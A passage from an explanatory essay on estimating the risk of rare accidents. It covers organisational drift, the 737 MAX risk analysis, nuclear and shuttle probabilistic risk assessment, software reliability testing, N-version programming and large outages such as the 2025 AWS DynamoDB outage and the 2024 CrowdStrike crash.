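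The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Rasmussen traced the accident to decisions in several departments and firms. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ferry heavier. Lorries were overloaded and the ferry carried too many passengers. Operations managers had moved it to a route with a different kind of berth and were pressing the crew to work quickly. Each decision saved somebody money or trouble, and the people who made it could not see what the others were doing. Rasmussen thought that if the crew had avoided the final mistake, something else would probably have set off the accident later.

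Rasmussen's model predicts the direction of drift but not its speed. An analyst who finds strong cost pressure, several layers of backup and no measurements of whether the backups work can reasonably predict that the safety margin will shrink, but can't predict when it will run out without measuring the distance to the boundary. Rasmussen therefore mainly recommended finding the boundaries and making them visible to the people doing the work. He expected that people would use up any extra margin that engineers simply added, and that safety campaigns would help only as long as managers kept them going.

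### The forecast for the 737 MAX

The warning about the Boeing 737 MAX included a number. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. The FAA issued a directive on 7 November reminding pilots how to respond, and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal. The FAA uses this kind of analysis to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it, as the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains.

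The FAA estimated that the MAX fleet would have 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA must at least issue a directive when the expected number of crashes exceeds 0.02, and this estimate was 770 times higher. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Boeing 737 MAX Report* adds that the estimate already accounted for the November directive and assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft over about 30 years. Airlines kept flying the MAX, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, bringing the deaths from the two crashes to 346, and the FAA then grounded the fleet.

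The figure of 15 crashes covers decades without a fix, but the FAA expected Boeing to have one by July 2019, so the risk of letting the aircraft keep flying until then was much smaller. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean one per 9,400 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying from December to July make about 230 aircraft-years. On the FAA's assumptions, the chance of another crash before the fix was therefore roughly 2.5%, or about 5% if only half of the eventual fleet was in service at any one time. An official could at least argue for accepting that risk.

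The weak point was an assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly if MCAS malfunctioned. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian that he had chosen the same figure in a different analysis because it seemed reasonable, after the pilots he consulted gave wildly different estimates. There were already signs that the figure was too optimistic for the MAX. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator, which he considered catastrophic. FAA guidance allows four seconds. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about this result.

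Another sign came from the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when a different crew met the same malfunction and landed safely. If only one crew in 100 failed, there should have been about 99 such landings for every crash, but the FAA knew of one. Neither crew had seen the directive, so later crews could be expected to do better, but nobody knew how much better. If one crew in ten failed, and the number of crashes rose in proportion, the chance of another crash before July would rise from 2.5% to more than 20%.

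FAA officials gave several reasons for letting the aircraft fly. Aerospace America reported that Administrator Steve Dickson, who took office after the crashes, told Congress the agency had believed the directive was enough. Ali Bahrami, the agency's top safety official, told the committee's staff that pilots were part of the system and that the FAA relied on them. In February 2019 he and his colleagues were still describing the Lion Air crash to congressmen as a "one-off".

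Information also moved slowly. FAA engineers did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, and managers were still reviewing a report on its safety assessment when the second happened, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform*. A board in Seattle reviewed the risk analysis, but Bahrami said he was not familiar with its details. The committee could not establish which senior officials had known about it.

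### Warnings that come to nothing

Everyone who tells these stories knows how they ended, and so is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened than it was before. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a little-known historical conflict, told some of them how it had turned out, and asked everyone how likely each possible outcome had been. People who had been told of an outcome rated it as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. They also thought the facts that pointed towards it were more relevant.

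Accident investigators have the same problem. Rasmussen pointed out that hardly anyone follows rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by "working to rule". An investigator can therefore find someone who broke a rule after any accident. A calculation supports Perrow's reply to Hopkins about warnings. Suppose that 10 of the 2,000 or so reports the NRC receives each year described something that would lead to a serious accident. A good reviewer who flagged 90% of the dangerous reports and 5% of the others would flag about 109, of which 9 would be dangerous. After an accident, it is easy to see which report the regulator should have read more carefully.

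Researchers who study only disasters choose their cases by outcome, just as the Berkeley group did when it chose organisations with good safety records. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their cases can show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure.

This objection weakens the claim that warnings make accidents predictable, but a false alarm often does little harm compared with an accident. *On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* treats choosing a threshold for acting on warnings as an optimisation problem. In the simplest version, acting is worthwhile if the reduction in the probability of an accident, multiplied by the harm the accident would do, is greater than the harm done by acting. Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut Challenger's risk by about 11 percentage points, so it was worthwhile if losing the shuttle and its crew was more than about nine times as bad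 as a delay. It clearly was, although most such delays would have turned out to be unnecessary.

### Telling drift from accepted risk

An organisation can accept a risk for good reasons and still be unlucky, so an accident alone doesn't show that it drifted. The best evidence of drift comes from documents written before the accident, which can show whether people set a limit in advance and what they did when they crossed it. Raising the limit because nothing had gone wrong so far is drift, while raising it because of a new test or a better calculation may be learning. The history of the O-rings looks mostly like drift, although the engineers did run tests and calculations, and Vaughan argued that these persuaded them the risk was acceptable.

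The MAX case is harder to classify. The FAA estimated the risk within weeks and had a date for the fix, which is more than NASA did with the seals. But the estimate depended on a guess about how pilots would react, and it is unclear how the FAA weighed the risk against the cost of grounding the aircraft. According to HSToday, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the agency had broadly followed its own process, but that its guidance was more than a decade old and that it lacked data on how pilots react. He recommended that the FAA document how it makes key decisions, such as whether to ground a fleet. Without such records, outsiders can hardly tell whether the agency considered a decision carefully or acted out of habit. The FAA also declined to discuss the analysis with the National Academies panel that reviewed its methods.

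Comparing organisations would be more convincing than studying any single case. Researchers could collect warnings from similar organisations, including many that had no accident, remove any mention of the outcome, and ask engineers to rate how well each organisation responded. If the organisations with poor ratings had more accidents after the warnings, drift would be useful for forecasting. Inspectors could also test safeguards directly, since Rasmussen's model predicts that they will decay where cost pressure is strong. Finding a broken safeguard by inspection takes far less time than waiting for an accident.

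## Estimating the probability of accidents that have rarely or never happened

When the FAA estimated the risk of the 737 MAX, it had one crash to work from. Designers of a new reactor or spacecraft usually have no accidents to work from, so they can't divide the number of accidents by years of operation. Instead they use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the chains of events that could lead to an accident and break them down into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as a pump that doesn't start. They then multiply the probabilities of the failures within each chain and add the results across chains.

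### Building a small tree

A hypothetical reactor loses its normal supply of cooling water about once a year. Two emergency pumps should then start, and either one can supply enough water. If both pumps fail, the operators try to cool the core another way, and they fail one time in ten. An event tree starts with the loss of normal cooling and splits at each safeguard into a branch where the safeguard works and a branch where it fails. Only the branch where both pumps and the operators fail ends with a damaged core.

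To find how often the emergency water fails, an analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. The water fails if both pumps fail or if the tank that feeds them is empty. Each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts, and the tank is empty once in 100,000. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen to cause the failure, and adds the probabilities when any one event is enough. Adding is nearly exact when the probabilities are small.

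- Both pumps fail: 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001
- The emergency water fails: 0.000001 + 0.00001 = 0.000011
- The core suffers damage: 1 per year × 0.000011 × 0.1 = 0.0000011 per year, or about 1 in 900,000

A real assessment has thousands of branches but uses the same arithmetic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an assessment also assumes analysts can list the ways of failing in advance. Perrow denied that anyone could do this for a complex system.

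### Pumps that fail together

The calculation above ignores common-cause failures, such as a maintenance crew putting the wrong oil in both pumps. If these make up 5% of each pump's failures, the pair fails with probability

0.05 × 0.001 + (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000051

That is about 5 in 100,000, or 50 times the figure for independent pumps. The yearly chance of core damage rises to about 1 in 160,000.

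Adding a third pump of the same kind would hardly help, because the shared causes would disable it too. A pump with a different design, power supply and maintenance crew would help a great deal. The result depends almost entirely on the 5% figure. At 1% the pair would fail about once in 90,000 times, and at 10% about once in 10,000. Engineers have few cases from which to estimate this percentage, because shared failures are rare.

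### The Reactor Safety Study

The first large assessment of this kind began in 1972, when the US Atomic Energy Commission asked Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to direct a study of American reactors. (He is not the Jens Rasmussen who wrote about drift.) The study took three years and cost about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had by then taken over as regulator, published it as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400.

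Rasmussen's team estimated that a given reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years. For the 100 reactors they expected by about 1980, this meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year. They thought most melts would kill nobody outright. They put the yearly chance of an accident at any of the 100 plants killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many in an American population centre. They estimated that the accident probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

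Critics attacked the calculations and the reassuring tone of the executive summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978 that it could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, but that the team had "greatly understated" the margins of error. The data were often sparse, nobody could properly quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistical methods were questionable. The group still considered fault trees and event trees the best tools available when there was adequate data.

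The NRC accepted these findings on 18 January 1979, according to documents that NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to a licensing appeal board. It withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. It also supported wider use of the method in the same statement, but the staff seem to have paid more attention to the criticism. Tom Murley, who later directed the NRC's reactor office, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

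Ten weeks after the statement, the core at Three Mile Island melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator errors as significant dangers, and the accident involved both. But the team had not considered how poor instruments might mislead the operators, so an article from the American Nuclear Society is too generous in describing the study as prophetic.

### Counting meltdowns

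*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compared the 1 in 20,000 estimate with the operating record. By 2014, commercial reactors worldwide had run for about 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year) and had three core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, though the observed rate depends on what one counts.

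| What one counts | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents, all designs | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Reactors that melted, all designs | 5 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Accidents in the two reactor types that Rasmussen studied | 2 | Under 15,000 | At least 1 in 7,500 |
| Accidents up to and including Chernobyl | 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Accidents from causes that analysts had recognised | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 |

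Counting each melted reactor separately gives a higher rate because three melted at Fukushima. The same tsunami hit all three, so they are poor evidence of how often accidents start, though good evidence of how one event can damage several reactors. Leaving out Chernobyl is fair to Rasmussen because his team studied only American pressurised-water and boiling-water reactors.

The last row comes closest to the prediction, but it is the least relevant to someone who lives near a reactor. Benjamin and colleagues count only Fukushima there, because analysts had not modelled the instrument problems at Three Mile Island or the operators' actions at Chernobyl. This tests how well analysts estimated the probability of the causes they listed, but a forecast of meltdowns also has to allow for causes that nobody listed.

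The estimate was probably too low, but not absurdly so. If every reactor had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting down each year, the chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 4%. The observed rate of 1 in 5,000 per year is just inside the margin of error that Rasmussen's team gave.

Industry researchers replied to the Lewis review at the time. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, on work by the utilities' Electric Power Research Institute, argued that the study's numbers were most likely pessimistic and, if optimistic, were off by less than a factor of four. The worldwide count now gives a factor of almost exactly four, so that limit has held up fairly well. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal Nuclear Technology, went further, concluding from operating experience that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. Chernobyl and Fukushima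 have made that claim very hard to defend.

Accidents can also be counted by cost. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) collected 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014, including some at uranium mines and fuel plants. Accidents costing at least $20 million had become rarer since the 1970s, and the paper forecast about one a year from then on. It put the chance of an accident at least as costly as Three Mile Island at 50% within ten years, and gave the same odds for one like Chernobyl within 27 years and one like Fukushima within 50. The ten-year period ended in 2025. Even a decade without such an accident would be only weak evidence against the forecast, which had put the chance of that outcome at 50% too.

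Wheatley and colleagues also maintain that assessments like Rasmussen's severely underestimate the risk, and they report two replies. The first, from specialists in the method, is that comparing these assessments with all accidents is unfair, because most cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant. This is a good defence of the method, but it means that nobody should quote the resulting number as the total risk. The second is that the industry makes changes after every accident, so old accidents are a poor guide to present reactors. Wheatley and colleagues answer that insurers find stable patterns in other industries that learn from accidents. Their own data suggest that learning helped with ordinary accidents, because the median cost of accidents above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million after 1980, but the most extreme accidents became more costly.

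### The space shuttle

There is less room to argue about what to count with the space shuttle, which flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. NASA lost two shuttles with their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated Challenger, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers' figure were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights is about 39% using the engineers' figure and less than one in a million using the managers'.

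The managers could have looked at the record of similar rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that great care might bring it a little below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets, which doubles the risk. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". According to Jones's *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, officials in one early risk study replaced a booster failure rate of about 1 in 40 with an assumed rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

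Jones traces this attitude to the Moon programme. NASA had calculated that Apollo had a less than 5% chance of success, and the agency's head stopped such work because he feared that "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Apollo then reached the Moon repeatedly without losing anyone in space, which gave NASA staff some reason to distrust the calculations. Jones thinks awareness of the danger made the engineers exceptionally careful. We can't tell from Apollo's record whether the estimate was badly wrong or the fear of failure helped prevent it.

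After 30 years of shuttle flights, Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used NASA's latest risk model to estimate how risky the past flights had been. The space news site collectSPACE reported the results as a 1 in 9 chance of losing the shuttle on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, which ended with the Challenger accident. Benjamin and colleagues give her figure for the first flight as 1 in 12. If these numbers are right, even the engineers underestimated the risk by about a factor of ten. But at those odds, NASA had only about a 25% chance of losing no more than one shuttle in its first 25 flights. NASA may have been lucky, or knowledge of the accidents may have made Hamlin's estimates too high.

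Hamlin found that the risk hardly changed over those 25 flights and then fell in steps, mainly after the two accidents. However, the estimated risk rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank and more debris struck the shuttle. Foam from the tank later fatally damaged Columbia.

Benjamin and colleagues recalculated the space shuttle's risk without what NASA had learned from its accidents, to see what a careful analyst could have estimated beforehand. Just before Challenger's last flight, that analyst would have calculated about a fifth of the risk in the later estimate. They also looked at other rockets, reactors and military equipment, and found that unknown or underappreciated risks were often four or five times as large as the known ones. They suggest adding an allowance to the calculated risk. It ranges from zero for a system with at least 125 uses and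 a stable record to nine times the calculated risk for a new design built in a great hurry. Adding this allowance is better than adding nothing, although most of the data come from spaceflight.

### What a clean record can show

Feynman pointed out that a string of perfect flights gives only an upper limit on the risk. If each flight has a probability p of failure, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest p that is reasonably compatible with the record:

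(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the probability of failure is about 3/n.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger, which gives an upper bound of 1 in 8 on the risk per flight and is compatible with the 1 in 10 that NASA calculated in 2011. Supporting the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 from experience alone would have taken 300,000 flights without a loss. When Rasmussen's team published its study, American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so the upper bound was 1 in 67 per year. Supporting the team's estimate of 1 in 20,000 from experience alone would have taken 60,000 reactor-years, or 600 years of running 100 reactors, so the rest of the team's confidence had to come from its event and fault trees.

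The rule assumes that every trial is equally risky. A redesign or a much colder launch day breaks that assumption, so earlier successes are weaker evidence. The rule also ignores near failures, which can be more informative than the number of successes. The seals on the shuttle's boosters had eroded on several of the 24 flights, and Feynman argued that such damage was evidence of high risk.

### Losses dominated by one event

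Probability is only half of an expected loss, and for some accidents the average size of the loss is even harder to estimate. Wheatley and colleagues fitted the costs of nuclear accidents since 1980 with a Pareto distribution. For an accident that costs at least $20 million, the chance that it costs more than x million dollars is

(20/x)^0.55

An accident ten times as costly is therefore 28% as likely. Since 10 × 0.28 = 2.8, accidents costing $1 billion to $10 billion add almost three times as much to the average as those costing $100 million to $1 billion, and each further tenfold range adds almost three times as much as the one before. The sum grows without limit, so the average is mathematically infinite. If the exponent were 2, an accident ten times as costly would be only 1% as likely, each range would add a tenth as much as the one below it, and the average would quickly converge to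 a finite value.

No accident can cost an infinite amount, so the actual average cost is finite. But it depends on how bad the worst possible accident is, and that accident may not have happened yet. Fukushima alone makes up nearly 60% of the total cost of the 174 accidents. Without it, the average would be about 40% of the present figure, and a worse accident could change the average as much again. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) also argues that safety analysis greatly underestimates nuclear losses.

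The exponent is uncertain because it is estimated from 59 accidents, and the cost figures depend on debatable choices, such as counting each death as $6 million. But any exponent below 1 gives an infinite average, and earlier researchers using smaller datasets found values between 0.6 and 0.8.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that this matters most for very small probabilities, because the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic may be much larger than the result. The full probability of an accident is

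P(accident) = P(accident | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(accident | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument)

where the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose someone in 1985 was 90% sure that the managers' argument for a risk of 1 in 100,000 was sound. If it was wrong, the best remaining guide was the record of solid-fuel rockets, which suggested a risk of about 1 in 25 for a vehicle with two of them. The overall risk would then be 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.04 ≈ 0.004, or about 1 in 250. That is 400 times the managers' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that their argument was wrong.

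Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case. Some people had feared that such machines could destroy the Earth, and physicists had calculated that the risk was tiny. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how easily such estimates can change. One team of physicists put the risk of a catastrophe below 1 in 5,000 on one set of assumptions. After a critic, Kent, pointed out problems in the analysis, the team revised its paper and lowered the limit to 1 in 50,000. The correction made the danger look smaller, so mistakes don't always hide risk, but it still changed the published limit tenfold.

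The formula is hard to apply to a collider because, if the argument is wrong, there is no record of destroyed planets from which to estimate the risk. It is more useful as a check. If a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a hundred similar reports contains a serious error, readers should not treat one in a billion as the actual risk. A separate argument for the same conclusion helps, but if both depend on the same theory, they can fail together, as the pumps do.

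### Ranking weaknesses

Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment can accept most of this criticism. They value the method mainly because it shows engineers which weaknesses to fix first, and it can do that even if the total is wrong. If the hypothetical reactor lost its normal cooling ten times a year instead of once, every yearly risk would be ten times as high, but the weaknesses would still rank in the same order.

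History gives this defence some support. Rasmussen's team drew attention to small leaks before the Three Mile Island accident. The early shuttle study whose failure rates officials replaced had found that the boosters were the greatest danger, and a booster failure later destroyed Challenger. Hamlin thinks the method is most useful for identifying the main sources of risk. The NRC now combines calculated probabilities with engineers' judgement when it regulates plants.

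Rankings can still be wrong when analysts miss a connection between failures. In the hypothetical reactor with independent pumps, an empty tank is ten times as likely as the failure of both pumps, so a manager would spend money on the tank. But if 5% of pump failures disable both pumps at once, losing both becomes five times as likely as an empty tank. NASA's analysts similarly underestimated the danger from foam until it destroyed Columbia.

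Engineers can test a ranking by changing the numbers they trust least. If 1% of pump failures are shared, the pumps and the tank are about equally dangerous, and at 10% the pumps are ten times as dangerous. An engineer could therefore justify giving the pumps separate power supplies and maintenance crews without knowing the true percentage.

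## Why testing cannot show that large software will not fail

The pumps in a fault tree have failure rates because pumps wear out, and engineers can count how often similar ones have failed. Software doesn't wear out. As Butler and Finelli (1993) point out in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, its faults are design mistakes, present from the first day. A program that crashes after five years of good service has received, perhaps for the first time, an input that it would always have handled wrongly. Its failure rate therefore depends on its inputs as well as the quality of its code, and the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another.

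Engineers who load a bridge with 10 tonnes and then 20 can assume that it will carry 15, and they can build it to carry 40 to be safe. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, explain that neither the assumption nor the safety margin works for software, because a tiny change of input can send a program down a different path. In one experiment, a programmer typed "y[i]" where the program needed "y[j]". The program still gave the right answer more than 99.8% of the time and passed its 200 acceptance tests. Passing was likely, since a fault that shows up in 0.13% of cases has a 77% chance of going undetected in 200 tests.

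### A billion hours

For airliners, the FAA usually requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli asked how long a tester would have to wait to see a single failure at this level. Their example, a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, is ten times stricter.

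| Copies running day and night | One failure per billion hours | One failure per 10 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114,000 years | 1.14 million years |
| 100 | 1,140 years | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 11 years | 114 years |

One failure is also too few to estimate the failure rate reliably. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the software meets the FAA's figure would take three billion hours of testing without a failure.

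Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement is unlikely to save testers enough time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment in which a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six faults. If the trend continued, the program would meet the stricter target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

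Testing improves reliability more and more slowly because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military-style command and control system in which increasing testing nearly 12-fold increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of these faults barely improves reliability, but a program with a thousand of them would fail about every five years.

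Faster computers help more. A program that receives one input a day could meet Butler and Finelli's target after about 16 months of testing at ten inputs a second, but flight controls already process at least that many in normal use. Looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. But the tester then has to trust the simulator and whatever checks the answers, and a mistake in either could spoil all the results.

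Testing can still support more modest claims. Under British nuclear guidelines of the early 1990s, analysts were to assume that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Engineers could support that figure by running about 30,000 realistic tests without a failure, which is feasible for a simple shutdown system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. The designers of a proposed British reactor, by contrast, needed a protection system that would fail no more than once in every billion times it was needed.

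### After a thousand hours without a failure

Littlewood and Strigini approached the problem from the other end and asked what a perfect test result should lead someone to expect. Suppose a program fails at random at an unknown rate of λ per hour, so its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). An observer with no other knowledge treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates. Averaging the chance of survival over all values of λ gives

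P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An observer should give a program a 50% chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should give it a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of lasting another million.

The starting assumption gives rates between one and two failures an hour as much weight as rates between zero and one, which few people who had hired competent programmers would believe. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who trusts the developers. In their example, the observer concludes after 1,000 hours without a failure that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have put the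 chance at about 46% before the test began, so almost all of the confidence came from somewhere other than the test.

Evidence that a program is reliable might come from its developers' record. If a method has produced ten successful programs out of ten, a similar calculation gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. But nobody can know that the first ten were reliable enough until they have been in service for a very long time, and the eleventh may be a different kind of program.

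### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers get reliable hardware from unreliable parts by running several copies of a part and taking the majority output. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed doing the same with software by having separate teams write versions of a program from one specification. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. No tester could measure such a low rate directly, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently.

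John Knight and Nancy Leveson, the engineer who distinguished reliability from safety, tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and told them not to discuss the work. They then ran each program that passed its acceptance tests on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

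Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times, but this happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Some students had made the same mistake, such as forgetting that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same difficult inputs.

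Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at UCLA, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a small problem, students who worked casually, and inadequate testing. They also cited a UCLA study with stricter procedures that had found very few identical faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed together, which can happen even when their faults are different. They added that a NASA-led experiment with 20 versions, which used procedures close to UCLA's and involved one of their critics, had also found that the versions did not fail independently.

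Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, although no experiment on short student programs can show how strongly the failures of large professional programs are linked. Voting still helped, as groups of three versions failed about 0.004% of the time, about 18 times less often than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk about fortyfold.

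Even better experiments cannot show that versions fail independently at the level of reliability aircraft need, as Butler and Finelli show with another example. Suppose single versions fail once in 10,000 hours and two of them fail together once in 100,000. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the tester might assume independence and calculate a risk more than 300 times too low. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun trying the method again because language models make extra versions cheap. Lower cost does not make the versions independent, and versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than those written by Knight and Leveson's students.

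### Outages that outlast their cause

Some failures come from how sound components interact under load, so testing each component separately would not find them. *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) describes a kind of outage that continues after its trigger is gone.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a service that can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700.

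1. Interference from another program cuts its capacity to 600. Requests pile up, and users' software stops waiting for answers.
2. That software automatically sends each request again, so the service now receives 1,400 a second.
3. The interference ends and capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. The service spends much of its time on requests whose senders have given up, and they keep retrying.

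The service will stay overloaded until someone turns off the retries or blocks enough users. In this simplified model, a service is vulnerable when

normal load × (1 + retries per failed request) > full capacity

With one retry per request, the system is safe below 500 requests a second but can get stuck in overload above that. Operators often run above such a limit because underused servers are expensive. Brooker (2021), an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), notes that retries reduce errors on ordinary days but add this vulnerability. He sees a similarity to Jens Rasmussen's model of drift, in which people also save money by using up a safety margin they cannot see.

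AWS, which rents computing power to other companies, had an outage that began in Northern Virginia at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), it started when software could no longer find the network address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other services depend. AWS ran three copies of the program that updates these addresses so that it could safely lose one. One copy ran unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one just as another copy was deleting old lists, and every address was erased. The fault was already in the software, but it took this sequence of events to trigger it.

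The database was working again by 2:40 a.m., but during the outage the system that manages AWS's rental servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to restore contact with so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines, and the system recovered at about 5:30 a.m. Further trouble with network connections lasted until early afternoon.

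Huang and colleagues classify four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade as metastable. Engineers can look for vulnerability to such failures in advance. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory with simulations to find the conditions under which a service could get stuck, and *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) offers a simpler model for the same purpose. Neither model can predict when a shock will trigger such a failure.

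### Releasing software to a few machines first

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to Windows computers around the world, and about 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis found that the update contained rules with 21 fields, but the program on the computers supplied only 20 values. Earlier updates had caused no trouble because they accepted anything in the 21st field, so the program never tried to read a value for it. The new update required one, so the program read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had also been written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

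CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers could not start up to receive a correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The company had let customers delay new versions of the program itself, but it sent this type of update to everyone at once. If it had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. It later introduced staged release, in which a company sends a change to a small group first and to others only if nothing goes wrong.

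Staged release works without a forecast because it most easily catches the faults that affect the most machines. If a fault affects a share q of machines, the probability that it appears in a first group of n machines is 1 − (1 − q)^n. A fault that crashes every machine would certainly appear in a group of 1,000. The probability would be 63% for a fault that crashes one machine in 1,000 and only 1% for a fault that crashes one in 100,000, but the rarer fault would do far less damage.

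The method works less well for faults that appear only over time, under full load or in unusual local conditions. The FAA's contractor had installed its new device at least 68 times before the ground stop of November 2026. Security companies also have reason to hurry, because customers remain exposed to attack while they wait for an update.

### Budgeting for failure and causing it on purpose

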